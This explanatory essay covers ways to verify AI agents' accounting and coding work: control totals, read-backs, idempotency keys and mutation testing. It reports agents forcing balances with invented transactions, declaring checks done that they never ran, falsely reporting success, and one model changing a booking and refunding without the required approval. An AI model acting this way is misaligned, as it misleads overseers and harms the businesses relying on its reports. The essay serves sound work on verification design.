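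Payment systems still use all three. In ACH, the US bank-transfer network, each batch of payments ends with a control record. According to Personify's *Company/Batch Control Record Format*, it contains the number of entries, their dollar totals, and a hash total of the receiving banks' identification numbers. A payment to the wrong bank would change the hash total, but a payment to the wrong account at the right bank would not. Infosec Institute's *Management, compliance & auditing* lists monetary totals, item counts, document counts and hash totals among the things for auditors to examine. Indiana State Board of Accounts' *Information Technology Controls* lists a guide to auditing application controls among the standards on which the state bases its own reviews.

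### The invoice batch, error by error

Suppose a clerk records the supplier number and amount of each of the 200 invoices as it arrives, and the amounts add up to €312,400. One invoice, from supplier 4471, is for €1,540. After the agent finishes, the harness computes the same totals from the ledger. Each row of the table shows how one possible mistake changes them.

| Mistake | Record count | Grand total | Hash total of supplier numbers | Supplier subtotals |
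|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,540 posted as €1,450 | Agrees | €90 short | Agrees | 4471 is €90 short |
| Invoice not posted | 1 short | €1,540 short | 4,471 short | 4471 is €1,540 short |
| Invoice posted to supplier 4417 | Agrees | Agrees | 54 short | 4471 is €1,540 short, 4417 is €1,540 over |
| One invoice €90 too low, another supplier's €90 too high | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Both are wrong by €90 |
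| One invoice €90 too low, another from the same supplier €90 too high | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agree |

The size of a difference can suggest its cause. According to the study notes in Coggle's *3. Recalculation of batch totals*, a difference divisible by 9 probably comes from two swapped digits. If adjacent digits a and b change places, and the right-hand place is worth p, the value changes by 9p(a − b). In the first row, a is 5, b is 4 and p is 10, so the difference is 90. In the third row, 4417 is 4471 with its last two digits swapped, so the hash total is 54 short.

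This is only a hint, since one in nine whole numbers is divisible by 9. Dropping a final zero also produces a difference divisible by 9. For example, posting €1,540 as €154 leaves the total short by €1,386, which is 9 × 154.

A record count can miss two mistakes that cancel out. If the agent drops one invoice and posts another twice, the ledger still has the expected 200 entries, and only the sums reveal the problem. A hash total has a similar weakness. If the agent swaps the suppliers on two invoices, the hash total stays the same, but the supplier subtotals change unless the two amounts are equal.

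When both sides have a complete list, a program can compare the entries line by line and catch every mistake in the table. Totals are most useful when the other side provides only a balance, as a bank often does, or when a quick test is needed to decide whether to search in detail.

### Separate paths

Comparing the two totals is useful only if they are calculated independently. Suppose the agent misreads a €1,540 invoice as €1,450 and records the wrong amount in both its own invoice list and the ledger. Both totals will be €90 short, so they will match. Someone other than the agent must therefore calculate the first total from the original invoices, and the harness should calculate the second from the ledger. The agent must not be able to edit either total.

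A small company can easily get an independent total. In *Claude is my accountant now*, Moriarity (2026) gave Claude a year of bank and payment records from a business with about $20,000 in revenue. Claude prepared the accounts in about six minutes and reported ending cash of $2,728.70. Moriarity then checked the balances at the bank ($2,638.11) and the payment company Stripe ($90.59), which add up to exactly that figure. The match is good evidence that no cash movement went missing, but it does not show that expenses were categorized correctly, because recording an advertising bill as a legal fee would leave the cash total unchanged.

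### Double entry and three-way matching

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as at least one debit and one credit, and the two sides must be equal. For the €1,540 invoice, the agent might debit office supplies and credit the supplier's account. If it enters €1,540 on one side and €1,450 on the other, the ledger can reject the entry. But an agent that misreads the invoice as €1,450 will normally enter that amount on both sides, so the entry still balances. An entry in the wrong account also balances.

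Current models also make most of their mistakes in choosing the account. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models on reconstructing 118 journal entries that seven organisations had posted for crypto-asset transactions. Models chose from a median of 569 accounts per task. In each model's best of three attempts, 97.8% of the amounts were right, but the account on which the treatment depended was right only 56.3% of the time. The answer key was what the organisation had recorded, so some of the "wrong" accounts may be defensible, but a check on debits and credits would miss those that are not.

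Three-way matching compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. It catches an invoice for 100 chairs when the company ordered 100 but received only 80, an error that no total of invoices could reveal. The receipt has to be current. In one task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent matches six invoices line by line and posts only those that agree. In a variant, somebody corrects a goods receipt during the run to account for rejected units, and an invoice that matched before no longer matches.

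The harness should perform the match itself, because an agent may report a match that it never completed. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent finds that a purchase order is approved and matches the invoice amount of $45,000, then declares the three-way match satisfied. The agent doesn't mention a goods receipt in its reasoning, and the order's procurement approval is still pending.

### Forced balancing in AccountingBench

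An agent that can post entries can make two totals agree without finding out why they differ. This is forced balancing, and bookkeepers call the entry that makes up the difference a plug.

The best-known case is AccountingBench, which the New York research team Penrose published in 2025. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes how models closed the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, using a year of its financial data. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a certified accountant's. Errors then accumulated until overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Lee's *AI In Accounting* reports that some models couldn't close even one month, and that the models tended to record income and costs when cash moved, although the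 company's accounts required recording them when they were earned or incurred.

The models nevertheless kept passing the benchmark's reconciliation checks. According to Penrose, quoted in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, a model could pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", which the instructions explicitly forbade. Forbidding this in the prompt was evidently not enough while the model could still write to one side of the comparison.

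### Accounting agents in 2026

Models still couldn't close the books reliably in the benchmarks of 2026, though these use different tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with Penrose's. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks in ten synthetic companies. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation tasks. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. The tasks were selected from those on which three earlier models had scored poorly, so the results probably understate how well agents handle routine bookkeeping.

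In one of the benchmark's published examples, matching totals misled a model. A law firm wanted to reconcile its ledger of costs advanced to clients with the corresponding account in its general ledger. Muse Spark 1.1 found a balance of $0.00 in both, confirmed several other totals, and reported that the general ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded as an expense $23,500 of contract attorney fees that belonged in the account for client advances. The fees were missing from both balances, so the two matched despite the error.

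*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that showing a model the difference can encourage forced balancing. Six models read documents from synthetic companies, wrote journal entries and reported a balance sheet. A separate program then posted each model's entries and calculated the resulting balance sheet. For four models, the program's balance sheet was exactly right 26 to 41 percentage points more often than the model's own, which is a good reason to have ordinary code calculate the totals.

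The program then told three of these models how much each section of the balance sheet differed from their entries and let them revise it once. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points. But some sets of documents contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice with the wrong total, and the right response was to identify it and not produce a balance sheet. After the feedback, the share of these cases handled correctly fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 points for Qwen 3 235B and 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, though the last drop may be chance. Tumpati and colleagues explain that telling a model the size of a gap leads it to close the gap instead of questioning the documents.

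In this experiment, the model produced both the entries and the reported balance sheet, so agreement between them didn't show that either was complete. Grok-4.3 recorded only 40% of the expected entries, and its balance sheet was largely consistent with the entries it did record.

It also matters who starts the check. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, put two errors into the tax records of each of 30 synthetic Brazilian companies. Fixed rules could find one error, such as an unbalanced entry or a forged control total, but the other required judgement. A rules program found 28 of the 30 rule-detectable errors and none of the others. Two agents that could call the same program as a tool found only 58% and 53% of the rule-detectable errors. In about four runs in ten, the agents used up their 60 tool calls without reporting anything.

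Theodoro and Theodoro then calculated what would have happened if the program had always run first and the better agent had only added its own findings. The expected loss per audit, based on statutory fines and the cost of false alarms, fell from R$9,140 to R$5,073. The agents could read a file that named the types of error, so their scores may be too high, but even with that help they missed errors the program would have found. The advantage of adding an agent also depends on the rules. In a later experiment with a stronger set, an agent added 9 true findings and 123 false ones.

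Agents also write data pipelines, which are programs that process each new batch of records without the agent. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) tested pipelines written by eleven models on 40 tasks. On a single fixed batch, 86% to 100% of them passed, depending on the model. The study then delivered the same records late, twice, out of order or after a crash, and compared the final table with an independent recalculation from the complete log. Between 7.0% and 79.2% of the pipelines that had passed now gave a wrong result without an error message. Repeated deliveries generally caused more trouble than changes of order. A company should therefore reconcile after every batch, because a pipeline whose totals match on the first day may still fail when the same invoice arrives twice.

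Kothari regraded all the stored pipelines and got identical verdicts. The check was sensible because *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) found that errors in an earlier pipeline benchmark had made agents look less capable than they were.

### How to prevent forced balancing

The agent's account should have read-only access to the control totals, and the ledger should reject any entry the agent makes that doesn't refer to an invoice in the batch. This would prevent the agent in the example from inventing a €90 entry to close the gap. It could still alter the amount of a real invoice, so the harness should also lock entries once the comparison starts.

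An unexplained difference belongs in a suspense account, a temporary account for items not yet classified. The harness posts the €90 there, and a named person investigates. The company must also decide what to do with the rest of the batch. According to Infosec Institute, it can reject the faulty transaction, reject the whole batch, hold the batch until somebody corrects it, or process it with a flag. For the invoice run, it makes sense to hold payments to supplier 4471 and release the others if their subtotals agree.

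A suspense account can itself hide errors. Theodoro and Theodoro classed items left in a temporary account as errors that require judgement, and their original rules program had no rule for them. The company should give every item in the account a deadline and should not close the month while any item is overdue.

Counts and hash totals must agree exactly. Amounts may need a tolerance of a few cents where the agent converts currencies, but a percentage tolerance is dangerous on a large batch. A tolerance of 1% on €312,400 would allow a difference of €3,124, which could hide an error twice the size of the missing invoice. The tolerance should also apply to the running total for the year, because small differences in the same direction can add up.

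Every adjustment needs a reason that somebody else can confirm. In an example from AI Lab Library's *Step 5, Bank reconciliation*, the bank shows $36,799.25 and the company's books show $37,949.25. A deposit of $2,300 had not yet reached the bank, and a check for $1,150 had not yet cleared. Adding the deposit to the bank's figure and subtracting the check gives the balance in the books. Both items are easy to verify because they should appear on the next bank statement. An adjustment labeled "Rounding difference, €90" gives a reviewer nothing to verify. The guide tells readers never to force a match with a plug, which is an entry added only to make the totals agree.

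The *FinBalance* result suggests another precaution: the harness can ask the agent whether any documents contradict each other, and record the answer, before showing it the size of the difference. Tumpati and colleagues did not test this sequence, but it would give the agent a chance to report a contradiction before it had a difference to reconcile.

### What totals cost and miss

The expense comes from obtaining the independent total and investigating differences, since adding up 200 numbers costs almost nothing. At five seconds per invoice, the clerk would enter the batch in about 17 minutes, which costs about $8 at $30 an hour. Comparing the amount and account number on every invoice by hand, at a minute each, would cost $100.

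The clerk's typing errors cause false alarms. If the clerk mistypes one amount in 200 on average, a batch of 200 invoices has a 63% chance of containing at least one typing error. Splitting the invoices into ten batches of 20 reduces the chance to about 10% per batch, and each alarm then requires a search through only 20 invoices. Where suppliers send the amounts as electronic data, a program can compute the first total without any typing.

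No total can reveal an error that affects both sides equally. An invoice that never reached the company is missing from both the clerk's list and the ledger. If a supplier sends an old invoice again under a new number, both sides include it. An outdated bank account number doesn't change any amount. A total of the payments the agent sent will match the ledger even though the bank later rejected the one for invoice 117.

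## Reading back the state after an action

To find a payment that the bank rejected, the harness has to check the bank's own records. This is called a read-back. After an action, the harness reads the affected record again and compares it with what the agent was supposed to achieve. For invoice 117, it would fetch the payment's status, amount and account number from the bank and compare them with the invoice.

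In aviation and medicine, "readback" usually means a check before the action. A pilot repeats an instruction to the air traffic controller, who listens for mistakes. A nurse who takes an order by telephone repeats the drug and dose to the doctor. An agent can do the same by showing a clerk a payment of "€1,540 to supplier 4471" and waiting for approval. The clerk may notice a wrong amount or supplier, but can't foresee that the bank will reject a correct instruction, which can only be discovered by checking the state afterwards.

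*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a train and then has to look for the confirmation email or query the booking's status.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why checks along the way can't replace a check at the destination. Its example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The paper lists what can go wrong: the disk may return bad data, the software may make a mistake while copying, the processor or memory may have a brief fault, the network may lose, change or repeat a packet, and either computer may crash halfway.

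Even a perfect network would leave the errors that arise in the disks, memory and programs, so Saltzer and colleagues conclude that the file-transfer program needs its own check, however much a designer reinforces these steps. Computer B reads the finished file back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every byte. If this checksum differs from the original file's, the program sends the file again. This comparison covers all the listed faults and most that nobody thought of. Reliable parts are still useful because they reduce the number of transfers the program has to repeat.

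For a payment, the status code 200 confirms only that the request was delivered. The company can't see whether the money reached the supplier's bank account, so the nearest record it can read is its own bank's list of completed and rejected payments. If the harness reads that list a second after paying invoice 117, it finds "accepted", which is true at that moment, but the rejection arrives overnight. Only a read-back the next morning would show that the payment failed. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and advise designers to identify the end points carefully.

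### Why a timeout is ambiguous

Suppose the harness sends a payment for invoice 88 and gets no response within 30 seconds. If the request never reached the bank, the harness should send it again. But if the bank paid and only its response got lost, a second request would pay the supplier twice.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives a formal condition for this kind of ambiguity. Let h and h′ be two possible histories of what happened. Γ(h) is everything the tool's interface shows the agent after history h, and A(h) is the set of next actions that are safe and consistent with the task. The interface is ambiguous when

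Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

The agent receives the same information in both cases, but no next action is right in both. A stronger model may be better at estimating which history is more likely, but it still can't guarantee the right action.

The interface can let the agent look up the payment to tell the two cases apart, or it can make one action safe in both cases. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is safe to repeat, because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Programmers call such an operation idempotent. Sending €1,540 is not idempotent, but an idempotency key can make it so. The harness attaches this key, a unique label, to the payment, and the bank stores it. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the first result and doesn't pay again.

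Wang measured the effect with AFT-Bench, a benchmark that keeps the task, model and fault the same and changes only the interface. In tests where the action took effect but the response was lost, interfaces with protections such as idempotency reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points over 72 matched pairs of runs. When Wang repeated the safety tests on a database that stores data permanently, the weaker interfaces caused nine duplicates and the stronger ones caused none.

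### Verify before retry

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combine a read-back with idempotency keys in a small program that wraps each tool:

1. The wrapper sends the action with an idempotency key.
2. If the tool reports success or a definite failure, the wrapper accepts that result.
3. If the outcome is ambiguous, as after a timeout, the wrapper waits and then reads the state without changing anything.
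4. A verifier compares the state with the action's postcondition and returns true, false or unknown.
5. On true, the wrapper reports success. On unknown, it waits and reads again. On false, it sends the action again with the same key.

If the wrapper runs out of attempts, it reports failure.

This design prevents duplicates better than it catches silent errors. Step 2 accepts a reported success without checking it, so it would miss the invoice that the ledger saved as a draft and confirmed with an entry number. To catch such errors, the harness should also read the state after a reported success. The last rule is also risky for payments. If the outcome is still unknown after the last attempt, the wrapper should report it as unknown, because reporting "failed" could lead the agent or a clerk to pay again.

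A key prevents a repeated action only if it stays the same on the retry. Mansoor and colleagues calculate it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period, so the key changes if an operator restarts the invoice run the next day. A key made from the supplier and invoice numbers would stay the same, and the restart would not pay the first 56 suppliers twice, provided the bank still had the old keys on file. For services that don't accept keys, the read-back is the only protection, but it can miss a delayed first request that takes effect after the wrapper has read the state and decided to retry.

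### What to compare, and when

The check has to cover a record's contents as well as its existence. One task that Mansoor and colleagues used is recording an invoice, where a fault can leave a table row with some fields missing. Their postcondition therefore requires that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount.

The check on the company's ledger should confirm that there is exactly one entry with this supplier and invoice number, that its amount and currency are correct, and that its status is "posted". Checking the status catches an entry left as a draft, and requiring exactly one entry catches duplicates. As with the invariants and control totals, the expected values should come from the invoice, not from the agent.

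Reading back too soon can cause false alarms. Many large databases keep several copies of their data, and a change can take a while to reach all of them. A harness that reads from a copy that doesn't have the latest change yet will report the entry as missing. Suppose that 5% of new entries take longer than two seconds to appear. If the harness reads each of the 200 entries after two seconds, it will raise about ten false alarms in a run with no errors. If it also retries after each false alarm, and the ledger doesn't support idempotency keys, it will create about ten duplicates.

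A missing entry should therefore count as unknown until the longest normal delay has passed. If the database allows it, the harness can avoid the problem by reading from the main copy. Waiting is unlikely to correct a wrong amount in an entry that is already visible.

### The simulated trial

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper on the invoice task and on a customer task, in which the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. A simulator introduced four kinds of fault. At the high fault level, the probabilities were 35% for timeouts, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial writes and 10% for conflicts with other changes. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite ran every combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

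| Task and fault level | Success, plain retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, plain retry | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper clearly reduces duplicates when faults are common, but the perfect success rate on the customer task is less convincing. At the high fault level, a fifth of the runs on that task had a duplicate effect, although the customer was supposed to get exactly one message. The success condition printed in the paper requires only that the customer is active and has an activation time. It doesn't count messages, and an incomplete postcondition like this can overstate how well a system works.

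The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the agent using the plain method was instructed to retry without checking the state and to leave out idempotency keys. Without the first instruction, some agents might have checked the state on their own.

Mansoor and colleagues did a separate run of the customer task at the medium fault level with parts of the method removed. Plain retry succeeded in about 58% of runs, the full wrapper in about 72%, and a version that read the state but never retried in about 80%. The version without retries also had the fewest duplicates, about 20% compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for plain retry. They treat the two versions that read the state as comparable. Retrying repairs some real failures, but each retry can also time out or create a duplicate. For a payment, it is reasonable to read the state automatically and let a clerk decide whether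 to send the money again.

### Effects on the agent's final report

A read-back can also correct what the agent tells its user. In another part of AFT-Bench, the tool sometimes reported success when the action had failed, or failure when it had succeeded. Giving the agents verified information about the state reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 matched pairs, with a 95% range of 18.1 to 37.5 points. In a smaller test with actions that only partly succeeded, the improvement was 51.9 points.

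The benefit varied widely by model, from 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Wang, GPT-5.6 Sol received the same evidence and could use it, but already reported cautiously enough to avoid these errors. However, if a cautious agent reports only that it couldn't confirm a payment, somebody still has to find out whether the supplier got the money. Wang caused all the faults on purpose, so the figures measure how much a read-back helps when a tool gives a false report, not how often tools do this.

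### A gate that never sees the agent's account

Writing a postcondition for every task takes work, which *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid. Its agent handles long jobs on a desktop computer, such as updating spreadsheets and calendars. When the agent declares a job finished, a separate model, the finish gate, receives the original task and access to the machine, with file editing blocked. The gate doesn't receive the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so a persuasive account can't influence it. It doesn't receive the correct answer either.

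The gate checks files and application data instead of the screen. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 looks the same whether it contains a formula or a typed number, but the file shows which it is. The gate also ignores evidence that exists only in an extra file the agent made. In one example, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloaded file had all 14, but the calendar's own data had only 8, so the gate rejected the result.

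On 105 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of such jobs, the agent declared itself finished and the gate gave a final verdict:

| | Gate rejects | Gate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully correct | 8 | 68 |
| Fully correct | 1 | 28 |

Eight of the gate's nine rejections were right, and it passed 28 of 29 correct results. But it caught only 8 of 76 faulty ones (10.5%). Of the results it passed, 71% were faulty, compared with 72% of all results that reached it, so a pass is almost no evidence that a result is correct.

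These counts describe the final verdict after up to three rounds of correction, so they leave out the errors that the gate helped to repair. The gate sent 28 tasks back to the agent, and 6 of those ended fully correct. Without the gate, the share of fully correct tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of about four tasks.

Most of the misses were wrong values. The gate worked from the same documents as the agent and tended to interpret them the same way, so it reached the same wrong answer. Yang and colleagues estimate that a check for missing, unsaved or misplaced results could have caught only 14 of the 68. They acknowledge that verifiers written for each task are better at checking values. In the invoice run, a general gate could detect that 3 of 200 entries are missing, but finding the one with the wrong amount requires a program that has the expected amounts.

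A model that inspects the state is still somewhat better than one that doesn't. In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator opens files and queries applications to judge several attempts at a task. Without this inspection, the share of tasks passed fell from 37.0% to 34.3% on 600 office workflows and from 49.5% to 46.0% on 97 banking tasks. These drops are modest, given that repeated runs varied by about two points. The choice of what to inspect also matters. In a budget example, the evaluator's early checks read only the workbook's labels and headers, while a revised version retrieved the figures needed to recalculate the totals.

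### Failed runs that looked finished

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an AI travel agent that told a customer it had added a request for a quiet room, although the booking's special requests field was still empty. The ThinkingBox test system gives the agent a fresh set of company records for each run and compares the final records with the expected ones. Its benchmark has 507 tasks from retail, travel, insurance, banking and consulting, and each model attempts every task 20 times.

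*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121,680 of these runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. In 67% of the failures, the agent's last message signalled completion, the agent had called at least one tool that changes records, and the last tool response contained no explicit error. A monitor that relied on those three signals would have counted these failed runs as finished.

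The records showed a wrong value in 78% of the failures, a missing change in 25% and an unwanted change in 43%. To find unwanted changes, a read-back has to cover more than the record the agent meant to alter. The harness can list every entry made since the run began and confirm that each belongs to one of the 200 invoices.

Microsoft's November 2026 follow-up post, *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, includes a harder case. A traveller wanted to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which required a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 runs, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and marked the request as solved. A read-back against the agent's own plan would have passed, because the agent had carried out that plan. ThinkingBox caught the error because its expected records left the booking unchanged. A company has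 no expected records for a new request, so it has to include the approval in the postcondition.

The repeated runs also show why a successful trial can't replace a read-back in daily use: an agent that posted an invoice correctly yesterday may well fail on a similar one today. Kimi-K3 completed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once but only 68 in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest average success rate in Microsoft's comparison, completed 241 every time. The tasks are synthetic, and these figures may not carry over to a particular company.

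A smaller experiment by a single developer compared browser agents' reports with the state of the page. Two models each attempted four simple web tasks 20 times. After each run, a program tested the page against a condition that the developer had set in advance and hidden from the agent. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent reported success but the page failed the test. The agents never correctly reported a failure, though five runs reached the step limit without a conclusion.

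Despite that result, agents' reports can still be accurate. Both models passed the login task every time, so their reports of success were true. When the developer deliberately ended the login session halfway through, one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. The agents seem to have noticed obvious failures but missed subtle ones. The experiment covered only four tasks, and nobody else has repeated it. Advani's larger study found that false success was rare where a second party could see the state.

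A third model in the same experiment shows why a program should make the comparison. After logging in, it saw a "Logout" link and correctly concluded that the login had worked. It failed in 34 of 89 runs, typically by clicking the link and logging itself out again. In one of them, it then falsely reported success, citing the "Login" link on the new page as proof.

### What a read-back costs and cannot reach

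Reading back a record usually takes one extra call and no model. The invoice run has 200 postings and 200 payments, so reading back each one adds 400 calls. If the harness waited five seconds before each call and did nothing else while waiting, the run would take 33 minutes longer. The harness can avoid most of this delay by working on the next invoice while it waits, or by fetching all the new entries with a single query at the end. Either way, it can hold back the agent's completion message until the read-backs are finished, much as SilentGuard withholds unverified counts.

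The postconditions cost more. Mansoor and colleagues point out that no program can derive them from the tool call alone, because they depend on knowledge of the business, such as the difference between a draft and a posted entry. If a programmer who costs $80 an hour needs four hours to write and test the conditions for posting and paying, they cost $320, or about 13 cents per invoice over a year of 200 invoices a month. For a task the agent does only once, writing and testing the conditions may cost more than having a clerk look at the result.

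Some effects leave no record that the company can read. A government portal may accept a form without offering a way to look it up later. If the agent emails a warehouse to hold order 552 until Friday, the harness can confirm that the message is in the "sent" folder and that the warehouse's mail server accepted it. It can't confirm that anyone read the message or understood which order to hold.

Park recommends different methods for machines and for people. An agent can check a machine's state, but people may misunderstand or refuse, so the agent has to ask them for confirmation. In its email, the agent can ask the warehouse to repeat the order number and the date, as a pilot repeats an instruction to the controller. If the reply gives order 525, the agent can correct the mistake before the wrong goods stay behind. If no reply comes, the harness should record the result as unknown and have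 someone call the warehouse.

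## Executable tests

When an agent writes a program for repeated use, such as a script that posts invoices, the company can try it on made-up invoices before letting it change the ledger. An executable test automates this by running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones.

A runtime assertion checks every real invoice, including cases that no person or program selected for a test, but a rare case first triggers it in the middle of a live run. A test can cover a rare case in advance, such as an invoice with a negative total, even if no supplier has ever sent one.

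A company can also test the agent itself. According to the survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the test conditions include the prompt, the model's configuration and the state of the tools, and the outcome can be a sequence of actions.

### Four types of test

| Type | Example for the invoice script | Usual author |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | The script posts an invoice for €1,000 net, €240 tax and €1,240 in total | Whoever writes the code, including an agent |
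| Property-based test | On 1,000 randomly generated batches, the script never posts the same invoice twice | A programmer who can state the invariant |
| Regression test | The script still handles a credit note that once made it crash | Whoever fixed the earlier bug |
| Hidden acceptance test | Twenty audited invoices from last year produce the entries that the auditor approved | The customer, or the makers of a benchmark |

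A property-based test checks an invariant, so it doesn't need an expected result for each input. Whoever writes the code doesn't see a hidden acceptance test while working.

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, combines regression tests with hidden acceptance tests. Each task is a real problem report from an open-source Python project. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent gets the report and the code but none of the tests. The acceptance tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The regression tests should pass before and after the fix, to check that it has not broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for quality.

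### Coverage and mutation testing

Like any other check, a set of tests has a detection rate. Code coverage, the usual measure of a test set's quality, is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. It doesn't measure the detection rate, because a line can run and produce a wrong value that no test checks.

Mutation testing measures more directly how well tests detect faults. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and counts how many make at least one test fail. Suppose an agent has written this function, which decides what to do with an invoice. All amounts are in cents.

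```python
def decide(net, tax, total, already_posted):
    if already_posted:
        return "duplicate"
    if abs(net + tax - total) > 1:
        return "mismatch"
    if total >= 500000:
        return "needs approval"
    return "post"
```

The agent also supplies four tests: an ordinary invoice for €1,240, the same invoice when it is already in the ledger, the same invoice with its total misread as €12.40, and an invoice for €9,920 (€8,000 net and €1,920 tax). All four pass, and together they run every line, so coverage is 100%. The tool then plants eight faults:

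| Planted fault | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| Confuses new invoices with posted ones | Yes |
| Subtracts the tax instead of adding it | Yes |
| Requires approval up to €5,000 instead of from €5,000 | Yes |
| Returns nothing instead of "post" | Yes |
| Rejects a rounding difference of exactly one cent | No |
| Accepts any total that is too high | No |
| Posts an invoice for exactly €5,000 without approval | No |
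| Compares the net amount, not the total, with €5,000 | No |

The tests catch four of the eight faults, a mutation score of 50%. Three more tests catch the other four. One has a total that is a cent too high, which the function should accept, and one has a total misread as €1,420, which it should reject. The third is an invoice for exactly €5,000, of which €4,032.26 is net, and it catches the last two faults.

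Some planted changes make no difference. If the tool replaces "more than 1 cent" with "at least 2 cents", the function behaves the same for every whole number of cents, so no test can fail. Somebody has to exclude such changes or the score will be too low.

Tests can miss errors even with a mutation score of 100%. The function doesn't check the currency, so it would post an invoice for $1,240 as €1,240. The mutation tool can only alter existing lines, so the missing currency check doesn't affect the score. The score therefore estimates how often the tests detect small mistakes in existing code. Like other measurements that use seeded faults, it may overstate how often they detect natural errors.

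*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on SWE-bench Verified. Additional tests written by a language model exposed at least one wrongly accepted solution in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not yet run raised this to only 198. A model then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, along with new tests to reject them, which raised the number to 251.

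### Accepted solutions that fail stronger tests

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 solutions that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If each agent attempted all 500 tasks, the original tests rejected about 3,960 solutions and missed at least 2,184 wrong ones, so they caught roughly 64% of the wrong solutions. The true share may be lower, because some of the solutions they rejected were probably correct.

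In one task, a program had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it accepted 25 solutions that fail when the password is a number. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another task whose test checks the repaired function's output but never runs a second function that also needs to change.

Other measurements vary. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports counterexamples to about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 solutions that had passed every hidden test. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that 15.7% of accepted solutions were wrong in SWE-bench Verified and 28.4% in the smaller SWE-bench Lite. But when Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on their 11,041 solutions, only 105 failed. UTBoost's percentages probably cover only the few tasks whose tests it had improved.

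Running all the tests a project already has is an easier improvement. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that scores were inflated because the benchmark skipped test files that the original fix had not modified. It also found that 7.8% of accepted solutions fail the developers' own tests, as cited in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

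### Security failures behind passing tests

Tests written for ordinary use rarely check whether an attacker could misuse the code. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, four of which divide the work among agents with roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. All seven used GPT-4o-mini. The runs produced 1,030 valid execution traces, which record what the agents did and delivered.

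The researchers first confirmed that the code parsed and passed the available functional tests. They then used a security scanner to search it for known dangerous patterns and scored how easily an attacker could exploit it. In 252 cases, the code passed the functional tests but raised a security alarm. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures, including 39 in which the agent had built a relevant but incomplete defence.

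| Type | Cases | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: a necessary protection is missing | 82 (48%) | The agent keeps a dangerous function call from the original code |
| Introduction: the repair adds a new weakness | 52 (31%) | The agent writes a password or signing key into the code |
| Inadequacy: the protection is incomplete | 36 (21%) | The agent adds a filter that an attacker can get around |

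In one omission, the agent was supposed to repair code that built a system command from user input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the unsafe call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs. Bai and colleagues conclude that greater test coverage alone is unlikely to eliminate such failures. A test with a hostile input could have caught this one, but someone would have had to know that the code needed such a test.

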